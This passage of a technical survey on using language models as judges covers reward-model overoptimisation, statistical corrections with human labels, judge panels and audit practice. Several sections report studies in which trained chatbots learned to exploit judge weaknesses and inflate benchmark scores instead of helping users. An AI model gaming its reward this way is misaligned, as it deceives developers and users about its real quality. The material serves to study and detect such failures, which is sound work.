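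But people may also have deferred to a confident explanation. "Reasonable" is an easy standard to meet, and GPT-4 could give a reasonable-sounding explanation for either verdict, as it did when it chose opposite winners on Japanese business etiquette. Its explanations could also be wrong. In another example from the paper, it added $100, $90 and $90, got $295 instead of $280, and judged a chatbot correct for giving the same total. A voter in a hurry could easily accept that sum because the steps are written out.

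Without a control group, the study cannot show whether GPT-4 was helping people or they were deferring to it. A better experiment would use questions with known answers and show some people a fluent argument for the right answer and others an equally fluent argument for the wrong one. People would change their votes mainly in the first group if GPT-4 had been helping them, and about equally in both groups if they had been deferring.

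Until someone does this, evaluators should not use such revised votes to validate a judge. If people had changed 34% of the votes that differed from GPT-4's, GPT-4's first-turn agreement with them (counting ties) would have risen from 66% to about 78% without any improvement in the judge.

### When a judge that disagrees with people is better

An LLM judge that disagrees with human labels should count as better only if its verdicts in those cases are closer than the labels to a standard the evaluator chose in advance. Cases where they agree can't show which is more accurate, because if one answer in each pair is right, the judge and the label are then either both right or both wrong.

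Suppose a judge and the human labels agree on 850 of 1,000 comparisons. An independent check of the other 150 finds that the judge was right in 100 and the label in 50, so the judge is five percentage points more accurate than the labels. To measure the judge's overall accuracy, the evaluator must also check a sample of the 850, because any mistakes the judge shares with the labels are among them. If both were wrong in 85 of the 850, the judge's accuracy is 86.5% and the labels' is 81.5%.

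The right independent check depends on the question. A program can be checked by running it, a factual answer by a specialist with enough time to consult sources, and a safety question by trained reviewers who apply the written standard. Reviewers should not know which verdict came from the judge or see its explanation, since that information may have swayed the MT-Bench voters. A second language model provides weaker evidence because it may have the same preferences as the first.

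Consistency tests can rule out a judge, but they cannot show that it is right when it disagrees with people. Feng and colleagues check whether a judge's verdicts stay the same when the answers are presented in a different order, and whether they fit into a single ranking, so that a judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. These tests need no human labels, and across 13 models their results had a correlation of about 0.8 to 0.9 with scores on benchmarks that do use such labels. But a judge that always chose the longer answer would pass both tests perfectly.

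A judge that disagrees with people is least likely to be right on matters of taste. Its verdict may still be better than a single careless vote, and we can check this by asking more people from the same audience without telling them the verdict. If most of them agree with the judge, the original label was a poor guide to what that audience wants. But if a large group of the intended readers has had time to consider two travel posts and still prefers the one the judge rejected, the judge is wrong about which post they like better.

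## What happens when the judge also trains the system?

A judge that prefers the worse of two travel posts gives an evaluator one wrong verdict. If a developer then trains a system on that verdict, the system becomes more likely to write posts like the worse one.

Developers can use a judge's verdicts to steer a system in several ways. They can filter training data, keeping only the answers the judge scores highly. They can have the system write several answers to a request and show the user the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-n selection. Or they can use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning. In each case, the system's answers move towards what the judge rates highly, including qualities it overrates.

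### The training loop

Song divides the making of preference data into three stages: a model writes candidate answers, a judge evaluates them, and the developer turns the evaluations into a training signal. In reinforcement learning, these stages repeat many times. One round of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the method behind most of the 2026 results below, works like this:

1. The system writes a group of answers, often eight, to the same prompt.
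2. The judge scores each answer.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each score.
4. The program adjusts the system so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely.
5. The adjusted system answers the next prompts, and the judge scores those answers.

A judge that gives every answer two points too many does no harm here, because subtracting the average removes the excess. The judge does harm when it overrates a feature that only some answers have. Suppose such a feature appears in 10% of a system's answers, and each round of training doubles the odds that an answer has it. After five rounds, 78% of the answers will have it.

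*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. In these terms, reward hacking means that training raises the bias instead of the quality.

### Picking the best of n answers

Best-of-n selection shows the same effect without any training. In an invented example, the quality of a system's answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the judge's score is the quality plus a random error with the same distribution. This judge picks the better of two random answers 75% of the time.

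Let mₙ be the average highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution. On average, the chosen answer's score is then √2 · mₙ, and its true quality is half that, mₙ/√2. The other half is the judge's error. As n grows, the chosen answer gets better on average, but the judge also overrates it by more.

Now suppose one answer in 200 has a serious flaw that gives it a true quality of −1 but makes the judge always score it highest.

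| Answers to choose from | Judge's score, random errors only | True quality, random errors only | Chance that a flawed answer is among them | True quality with flawed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5% | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 2% | 0.69 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 8% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 39% | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 99% | −0.98 |

With 16 answers to choose from, the judge is still useful. With 1,000, it nearly always picks a flawed answer, and the developer would do better to choose at random. An ordinary agreement test would hardly reveal this. Only about 1% of random pairs contain a flawed answer, so the judge's agreement with the truth falls just from 75% to 74.4%.

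### Early results

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in reward models. Human labels were too expensive for the experiment, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of people. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, then used these to select answers or train a system. As they pushed harder, the small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. For best-of-n selection, the large model's score followed

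R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from what the system would normally write, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. They also point out that random, normally distributed errors cannot produce the fall, as the third column of the table illustrates. Other errors must be involved, such as large ones on unusual answers.

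More human labels help, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. If K is not the limit, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 25%. A reward model again stood in for people, this time one with 70 billion parameters.

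Early experiments with AI feedback were more encouraging. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) compared systems trained on a language model's preferences with systems trained on people's. For summaries, human evaluators preferred the AI-feedback system to a baseline without preference training 71% of the time, and the human-feedback system to the same baseline 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. When comparing the two systems directly, evaluators preferred the AI-feedback system 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. They also rated 88% of its replies harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback system.

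This is good evidence that a judge can replace human labels in training, because people made the final comparison. However, both systems wrote longer answers than the baseline, which may have influenced the raters. Equal results after one training run also don't show what would have happened with more training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* recommends starting with AI feedback but predicts that larger projects will eventually add human data.

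### Judges with checklists

Many developers now give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt, and set the reward to the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions this way, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded the same answers to a separate set of questions. The score GPT-4o-mini gave climbed to 72%, while the score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, Claude's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

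A constant difference in strictness could explain the gap between the two judges' scores, but not why Claude's fell while the training judge's rose. To counter this, the researchers left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that the system could not rely on any one of them. This raised the scores Claude gave late in training by up to 3 points on medicine and 7 on science. It hardly changed the peak scores, so stopping training at the peak would have worked about as well. A developer needs a signal other than the training judge's score to find that peak.

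A better training judge also helps. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared two training judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, the second of which agreed much more closely with a panel of three leading models. They took the criteria that each judge newly counted as met and calculated the share that the whole panel rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. So the stronger judge made fewer mistakes, and the system did not learn to cause more of them.

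### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a judge that reasons before scoring is a safer source of rewards. They studied general requests for which no program can check the answer. GPT-OSS-120B was the reference judge, scoring answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores, some with reasoning and some without, then used each model's scores as the reward for training three chatbots. Throughout training, the reference judge scored the chatbots' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

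Nearly all the chatbots eventually got top marks from the judge that trained them. The reference judge's scores depended on which type of judge had trained the chatbot. The table reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
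| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the reference judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, trained without the reference judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, trained without the reference judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

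Agreement predicted these results poorly. The judge with the highest agreement led to low scores, while a much smaller one with lower agreement led to high scores. Among judges without reasoning, larger ones only delayed the decline.

The researchers read more than 100 answers from one of the high-scoring chatbots in the last two rows, which was built on Llama 3.1 8B. They found that it had learned to score well by exploiting weaknesses in the judge instead of helping the user. The reference judge still didn't detect this after they changed its instructions several times. One plausible explanation is that the small judges picked up the reference judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so the same answers could exploit both.

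The same chatbot scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, ahead of Gemini 2.5's 85.2%. This test used different questions, and its judge, GPT-4.1, compared answers in pairs. Another version of the chatbot, trained with a pairwise judge, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. A reader who saw only the leaderboard would conclude that a small open model had caught up with one of the best models of 2025.

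The study includes no human votes on the trained chatbots, so it does not measure how much worse people would have found them. The two chatbots built on Qwen models also did less well on Arena-Hard. Still, one clear case shows that a high score from a strong judge does not guarantee a better system, even when the questions come from a different company's benchmark.

### Why the final test needs people

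If the training judge also scores the final test, the scores will again reward the bias that training has increased. A second judge may not help, because it can share the bias. Claude's verdicts exposed some of GPT-4o-mini's errors in the medical experiment, but GPT-4.1's did not reveal the problem in the Arena-Hard test. A second judge is likely to share more of the training judge's errors if the two models are related or if the training judge learned from the second judge's verdicts.

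Judges can also share a flawed rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even with the stronger training judge, strong judges preferred the trained system when they used the rubric and the original when they didn't. The trained system's answers were more complete, but the judges without the rubric rated them lower on factual correctness, relevance and conciseness.

An independent human test would compare the trained system with the version from before training. The raters should come from the intended audience, have supplied no labels for the judge, and see answers to new prompts without knowing which system wrote them. If the training worked, they will choose the trained system in more than half of the comparisons. If it only exploited the judge, the judge's score will have risen while the human win rate is at or below 50%. Repeating the test at several points in training would show when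 the judge's score and the human win rate began to diverge. People can still make the same mistake as the judge, as they did when they rewarded flattery, so some raters should have time to check the answers.

A single round of human ratings is harder to interpret. *CogEvol* (2026), a system for generating educational web pages, uses the same judge for training and for its benchmark. On 128 pages, the judge's average score was 0.54 and the average human score was 0.25, although the two ranked the pages similarly, with a correlation of 0.749. Without ratings from before training, we can't tell whether training caused any of the difference in scores.

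### Choosing a judge before training

Most developers can't afford to train a system with every candidate judge and ask people about the results, so they need a cheaper test that predicts the outcome. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for one in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, the paper that introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). They trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO, each using a different reward model. For each of 8,000 prompts, the reward model scored 16 answers, and the highest-scoring one became the preferred answer in a training pair. They then put the nine systems on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 human votes.

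LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* reports scores between 1172 and 1216 for the nine systems, compared with 1178 for the original model. On the usual Arena scale, the best would beat the original in about 55% of votes. Four scored slightly below the original, though by too little to rule out chance. Much of the training therefore produced no visible benefit for users.

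The best predictor of these scores was accuracy on individual comparisons, measured as how often a reward model agreed with human voters, excluding ties. The correlation was 0.77, and it rose to 0.80 when the researchers gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories, perhaps because a system in training can exploit any weak spot. How well a reward model ranked 20 chatbots had almost no correlation with these scores, and RewardBench scores correlated negatively with them.

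One reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, shows how this can happen. On difficult prompts, its ranking of the 20 chatbots correlated at 0.95 with the voters' ranking, but it chose the same answer as the voter only 56.6% of the time. Errors on single answers can average out in a ranking, but training uses the answers one by one. The system trained with this model scored 1173. LMArena therefore suggests evaluating reward models by accuracy if they will be used for training and by rank correlation if they will be used to compare systems.

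These correlations are rough. With only nine systems, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also tried many measures, so the best one probably looks better than it is. They used one base model and one round of DPO on fixed answers, which gives a system less opportunity to exploit a judge than long reinforcement learning does. Liu's experiment gave the system that opportunity, and agreement did not predict the outcome.

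A judge's scores can also correlate with the correct ones overall without being much help in choosing the best answer to a prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 choose among four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores supplied with the dataset, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from recognising which prompts tended to have good or bad answers, which doesn't help to choose between answers to the same prompt. GPT-5's choices achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have brought. It also gave equal scores to two-thirds of the pairs of answers. In a separate test with two answers at a time, asking GPT-5 to compare them directly raised its share of the possible improvement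 from 21% to 61%, although the test included some very easy pairs.

Ties matter in training too, because GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of answers with identical scores. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared true/false verdicts on each criterion with scores from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the finer scores were less accurate in all four settings but led to better systems in seven of eight comparisons. Most of the gains were small, such as 0.269 versus 0.261 on HealthBench. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from the judge's family, graded the trained systems, so human votes might not show the same gains.

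## Can human labels correct a biased judge?

An evaluator who can't afford human labels for every answer can collect them for a sample and use the sample to correct the judge's scores. This takes a calibration set, meaning items that both people and the judge have labelled. It shows how often the judge counts a system's real wins as wins (a) and how often it wrongly counts losses as wins (b). Since the judge measures a win rate of a · w + b · (1 − w), the true win rate is

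w = (measured rate − b) / (a − b).

When GPT-4 compared its own answers with another model's, it picked its own 94.5% of the time when humans preferred them, and 57.5% of the time when humans preferred the other model's. At those rates, its measured win rate would be 76% against a rival whose answers humans prefer half the time. Subtracting the 57.5% and dividing by the difference between the two rates recovers the true win rate: (0.76 − 0.575) / (0.945 − 0.575) = 50%. This correction dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it to estimate how many people have a disease from the results of an imperfect screening test.

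### What the correction costs

Dividing by 0.37 also multiplies the sampling variance by 1/0.37², or about 7.3. With 1,000 verdicts, the 95% margin of error is 2.6 points for the measured 76% but 7.2 points for the corrected 50%. The evaluator can shrink the margin by collecting more verdicts, which are cheap, but this doesn't improve a and b, which are also estimates.

Lee and colleagues give a variance that includes this uncertainty:

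[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − w)² · b(1 − b)/m₀ + w² · a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a − b)².

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of judge verdicts, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of human-labeled wins and losses in the calibration set. With 100 of each and unlimited verdicts, the margin of error for GPT-4's corrected win rate is about 14 points. Counting 200 human votes without the judge would give a margin of 7 points, so even after correction, this judge gives a less precise estimate than the human votes alone.

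A more accurate judge can make the correction worthwhile. If the judge errs equally often on wins and losses, Lee and colleagues' results imply that the correction beats human votes alone only when the judge is right more than 85.4% of the time. Just above that threshold, it does so only for win rates near 50%. At 90% accuracy, it does so for win rates between 17% and 83%. GPT-4's 85% agreement with the MT-Bench voters is just below the threshold, and the roughly 70% typical for closely matched systems is far below it. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough.

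The correction removes bias. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the Arena votes as the calibration set, it reduced the average error for all six systems from the MT-Bench study. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate similar systems.

Lee and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval narrower than 10 points. The judge measures a win rate of 30% and b is 0.3, which implies that the true win rate is zero. The interval is narrow partly because it cannot extend below zero. For the same judge (a = 0.9) and two equally good systems, an interval that narrow would take about 640 labels according to their variance formula, compared with about 380 using human votes alone. The evaluator can save some labels by first labelling about ten wins and ten losses, then labelling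 more of whichever kind adds more to the uncertainty.

### Adding the gap between people and the judge

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the division. The evaluator averages the judge's verdicts over many items, then adds the average gap between the human and the judge's verdicts on a labelled subset:

w = (1/N) Σ judgeᵢ + (1/n) Σ (humanⱼ − judgeⱼ).

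A verdict is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Suppose the judge prefers a system in 57.5% of N = 10,000 comparisons that people haven't labelled. On another n = 400 that people have labelled, they prefer the system in 196 (49%) and the judge prefers it in 226 (56.5%). The judge's win rate is 7.5 points too high on the labelled comparisons, so subtracting 7.5 points from 57.5% gives a corrected win rate of 50%.

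The variance of this estimate is

Var(judge)/N + Var(human − judge)/n,

compared with Var(human)/n for human labels alone. The method therefore saves labels when the gap varies less from item to item than the human verdict does. A judge with a = 0.9 and b = 0.25 would give the results above on average. The margin would be 4.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the 400 labels alone, and the evaluator would need about 560 labels to match it without the judge.

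If the judge's verdicts correlate only weakly with people's, the second term can exceed the variance of human labels alone. A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the average human verdict and adds a fraction λ of the difference between the judge's averages on the N unlabelled and n labelled items. Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and λ = 0 uses only the human labels. The best λ in the example is about 0.64, which makes the estimate with 400 labels as precise as one from about 680 human labels alone. For GPT-4 judging itself against an equal rival, the gain is at most 23%, which is small, but the inverted formula did worse than human labels alone.

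### Why the saving is often less than half

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how far a judge can reduce the need for human labels. However many verdicts the judge gives, combining them with n human labels produces an estimate no more precise than n / (1 − ρ²) human labels would produce alone, where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge verdicts. The proof covers any unbiased estimate from randomly chosen items with two possible verdicts.

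The paper's main result is that a judge no better than the system it tests can at most double the effective number of human labels. This limit applies when the judge agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than the tested system succeeds, because ρ² is then at most 0.5. Success means answering correctly in a test with correct answers, or winning the comparison in a pairwise test.

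For example, suppose a system answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge is right about 90% of its answers. The judge then makes mistakes as often as the system does. At best, it rejects every wrong answer and an equal number of right ones, so only half of the answers it rejects are wrong, and people still have to find out which. In this best case, the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels (ρ²) is 0.44, and combining the two estimates the system's accuracy as precisely as 1.8 times as many human labels would alone.

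The limit matters most for the newest systems, which may be better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which the judge's answers to yes/no questions serve as the answer key. If the systems under test get right everything the judge does, and more, their ranking is exactly reversed, because every answer that improves on the judge's is marked wrong.

In comparisons between chatbots, the factor of two often doesn't apply. Two equally good systems each win 50% of the time, so any judge that does better than chance agrees with people more often than either system wins. The general ceiling still holds, and the table shows it for two equally good systems and a judge that errs equally often in both directions.

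| Judge's agreement with people | Most that 100 human labels can be worth |
|---|---|
| 70% | 119 labels |
| 80% | 156 labels |
| 85% | 196 labels |
| 90% | 278 labels |
| 95% | 526 labels |

If a judge agrees with human labels 70% of the time, even an unlimited number of its verdicts reduces the human labels needed by at most 16%. Savings have been modest in practice. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, Dorner and colleagues found that the verdicts could not double the effective number of human labels for any of the six systems, though they could come close for some. In earlier work that combined prediction-powered inference with language models, the gain rarely exceeded 50%.

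A judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by more when judging is much easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit on this reduction rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts also helps a little. Even a factor of two is valuable when the raters are expensive experts.

A judge that often agrees with people does not necessarily reduce the number of human labels needed, because it can reach high agreement just by favouring the system that usually wins. High agreement also still allows a large bias. With 85% agreement, the judge's win rate for a system can be up to 15 points too high or too low, so agreement alone guarantees the right order only if two systems' win rates differ by more than 30 points.

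### May a judge replace a rater?

Some evaluators want to know whether the judge can replace a person on a labelling team, and don't need a corrected win rate. The alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed in 2025, requires a small set of items that at least three people have labelled. The evaluator sets one rater aside, checks on each item whether the judge or that rater is closer to the remaining raters, and repeats this for every rater. Ties count for both, so in one comparison over 100 items, the judge might be at least as close as the rater on 88 and the rater at least as close as the judge on 84.

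For each human rater, a significance test checks whether the judge's share is higher than the rater's share minus a margin. The margin allows the judge to be slightly worse than the rater because the judge is cheaper, and it is larger when the raters are experts. The judge passes overall if it passes this test for at least half of the raters.

This is better than an arbitrary cutoff for agreement, because it measures the judge against how well people do the same task. But a judge can pass easily when people disagree a lot, because it only has to pick the more popular answer. That is how GPT-4 could agree with MT-Bench voters more often than they agreed with each other. The test also averages over all the labelled items, so a judge could pass and still favour one system. Passing therefore doesn't remove the need to estimate a and b.

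Checking a judge against people takes labels too, and *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh et al., 2026) proposes a way to use fewer. The method draws 20 random subsets of the items and measures how well the judge agrees with other language models on each. People then label the subset where this agreement is closest to its value on the full dataset. Across 15 datasets, the method estimated judges' agreement with people with 18.7% less error than a random subset did, which corresponds to 32.5% fewer labels. It was less impressive at deciding whether a judge was above a required level, beating random selection in about 65% of cases. It also assumes that a subset with typical agreement between models has typical agreement between the judge and people. Because the labeled subset is no longer chosen at random, the estimate is no longer unbiased.

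### Treating the judge as a surrogate

Medical researchers often measure a surrogate outcome, such as blood pressure, when the outcome they care about, such as heart attacks, would take years to observe. An evaluator can likewise use the judge's verdict as a surrogate for human preference. The simplest method is to estimate from the calibration set how often people prefer a system's answer when the judge prefers it and when the judge doesn't, then apply these rates to new verdicts. This requires the same rates to hold for the new verdicts. Once we know the verdict, knowing which system wrote the answer shouldn't help us predict what people prefer. Self-preference breaks this condition because a judge's verdict for its own answer is weaker evidence of human preference than its verdict for another system's.

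Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, try to model such differences directly. They assume that people and the judge both respond to the same hidden score for an answer, and that the judge's score is

β · (human score) + γ · (features),

where the features are known properties such as length or formatting. The evaluator converts the judge's probabilities into scores, then fits a logistic regression that predicts the human labels from these scores and the features. With β = 1 and an invented γ of 0.8 for formatting, a judge that gives the only formatted answer an 80% chance of being better has a log-odds score of 1.39. Subtracting 0.8 leaves 0.59, a 64% chance that people prefer it.

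The method brought six judges closer to human ratings on two benchmarks, one of them Chatbot Arena. It can correct only for features the evaluator includes, and it assumes that their effects are additive. It corrects the judge relative to human taste, and Maia Polo and colleagues warn that removing a preference people share can make the judge match them less well. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* found this on SummEval, where human scores rose with summary length and removing the effect of length made it harder to find the best summaries. On LLMBar, where length was irrelevant to the correct answer, the same correction helped.

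### Do several judges cancel out each other's errors?

Replacing one judge with a panel might avoid the need for human labels, since the judges' individual quirks could average out. In an early test, Verga and colleagues had Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 vote on whether answers to factual questions matched a reference. On one dataset, Natural Questions, the panel's agreement with human raters, measured by kappa, was 0.763, compared with 0.627 for GPT-4, and the panel cost about a seventh as much to run.

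However, GPT-4 was a weak baseline in this comparison. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa to 0.725, and Haiku alone reached 0.749. Checking an answer against a reference is also a much narrower task than predicting which answer people will like.

Panels work well only if their members make different mistakes. A majority vote of five independent judges, each right 70% of the time, is right 84% of the time. In their 2026 study of judge upgrades, Yang and colleagues modelled correlated errors. With an error correlation of 0.7, the formula they used gives the panel an accuracy of 70.6%, so adding four judges to the first barely improves accuracy.

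They measured correlations of about that size when MiniMax models voted repeatedly on the same LLMBar items, and of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. Going from one vote to five raised Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, but that judge did worse than guessing, so independent votes would have lowered its accuracy. Stronger evidence comes from panels made of a single model, where predictions that allowed for correlation were always within two points of the real accuracy, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by eight or nine. Mixing different models also improved accuracy less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

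Unanimous votes from one judge are weak evidence for the same reason. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) concludes that a model's consistency with itself indicates correctness only under some conditions and should not serve as a confidence score on its own. A panel can still judge better than any of its members, but the evaluator has to calibrate it against human labels, as with any other judge.

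### What every correction needs

All these corrections treat the human labels as the truth. If voters choose the better answer 90% of the time, a system whose answers are better in 70% of comparisons will win 66% of the votes, and a perfect correction will return 66%. If voters reward flattery, the corrected score will be higher for systems that flatter. Reliable labels also take work to collect. In *Dear Algo*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked a judge that decides whether posts on Meta's social network Threads match what a user asked to see. They collected 900 ratings of 300 request-post pairs, but the raters were unanimous on only 118 pairs. Another rater settled 178 of the rest, and the researchers excluded four for lack of evidence. In the end, people agreed with 94.4% of the judge's "relevant" verdicts.

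The calibration set also has to resemble the items being evaluated. In the invented example below, people prefer the system in 50% of the calibration comparisons but only 30% of the new ones, perhaps because the new questions are harder. The judge has a = 0.9 and b = 0.25 in both sets.

| Method | What must stay the same | Estimate for the new items (truth: 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels from the calibration set | The true win rate | 50% |
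| The judge's verdicts, uncorrected | Nothing, but the judge must be unbiased | 44.5% |
| Surrogate method | What people prefer, given the judge's verdict | 41.4% |
| Prediction-powered inference | The average gap between people and the judge | 37% |
| Inverted formula | The judge's error rates | 30% |

Lee and colleagues prefer the inverted formula for this reason. If people label a random sample of the new items instead, the problem disappears, and prediction-powered inference usually needs fewer labels than the inverted formula. The inverted formula is right here only because a and b stayed the same, and harder questions may change them too.

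Error rates also differ between systems, so an evaluator needs to estimate them for each one. In the earlier example, people prefer one system in 55% of comparisons and another in 50%, but the judge favours the weaker system, so the measured rates are 53.5% and 57.5%. If the evaluator estimates the error rates on the first system (a = 0.85, b = 0.15) and applies them to both, the corrected rates are 55% and 60.7%, which widens the weaker system's false lead from 4 points to 5.7.

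The damage was much greater in Fiedler's biology test, where Mistral Large wrongly put Gemma 3 behind Qwen 2.5. The corrections gave these estimates of Gemma 3's lead, which was really 4.8 points:

| Method | Gemma 3's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Inverted formula, same error rates for both systems | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Inverted formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
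| PPI++, separate labels for each system | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing the error rates gave a far worse result than making no correction. Estimating them separately removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful, because a − b was small for Gemma 3's answers. Only PPI++ put the right system ahead, and even its interval missed the true value. Doubling the number of labels narrowed the interval but didn't bring the estimate much closer to the true value. When a − b is close to zero, the sensible response is to find a better judge or rely on people.

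Separate calibration makes each new system more expensive to test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and includes a version of the method for judges whose accuracy differs between kinds of answers. Such methods can make better use of human labels, but they still depend on realistic information about how often the judge errs.

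Finally, the error rates apply only to one version of the judge with one prompt. Suppose an evaluator has estimated a = 0.9 and b = 0.25, and the provider then replaces the judge with a fairer version, with a = 0.85 and b = 0.15. For a system with a true win rate of 50%, the new judge measures 50%. The old correction turns this into (0.50 − 0.25) / 0.65 = 38.5%, so the system seems to have become much worse. The human labels are still good, so the evaluator only has to run the new judge on the same calibration items to get new error rates. Wang and colleagues treat the model version, prompt, rubric, scale, settings and threshold as one instrument, so a change to any of them requires a new check.

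### Auditing a judge

Google published guidance on checking LLM judges in October 2026. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google advises teams to score the same output several times to see whether the judge is stable, and to measure the judge's agreement with human experts using a statistic that corrects for chance. Google also advises giving each criterion to a separate evaluator and running at least two models on the same output.

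The comparison with experts matters most, because the other two parts can't show whether the judge is right. Separate evaluators for accuracy and tone may well stop good formatting from raising both scores. According to Lagonsin, Google also suggests that agreement between models can help teams notice declining quality without immediate human review, but this won't work if the models share errors. Such an audit also wouldn't produce a corrected score or show whether the judge treats two systems equally.

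Fiedler's checklist for published results covers those gaps. Fiedler asks evaluators to state whether and how they corrected the scores, how many calibration labels they used, and whether the systems shared those labels. Fiedler also asks them to report the judge's error rates, a − b for each system, and the difference between systems, all with confidence intervals. If the interval for that difference excludes zero, there is a strong reason not to share error rates. Yang and colleagues would add the share of the judge's outputs that the scoring script could read and what it did with the rest. In one of their own experiments, the script counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A, and without the raw outputs they could not tell how often this had happened.
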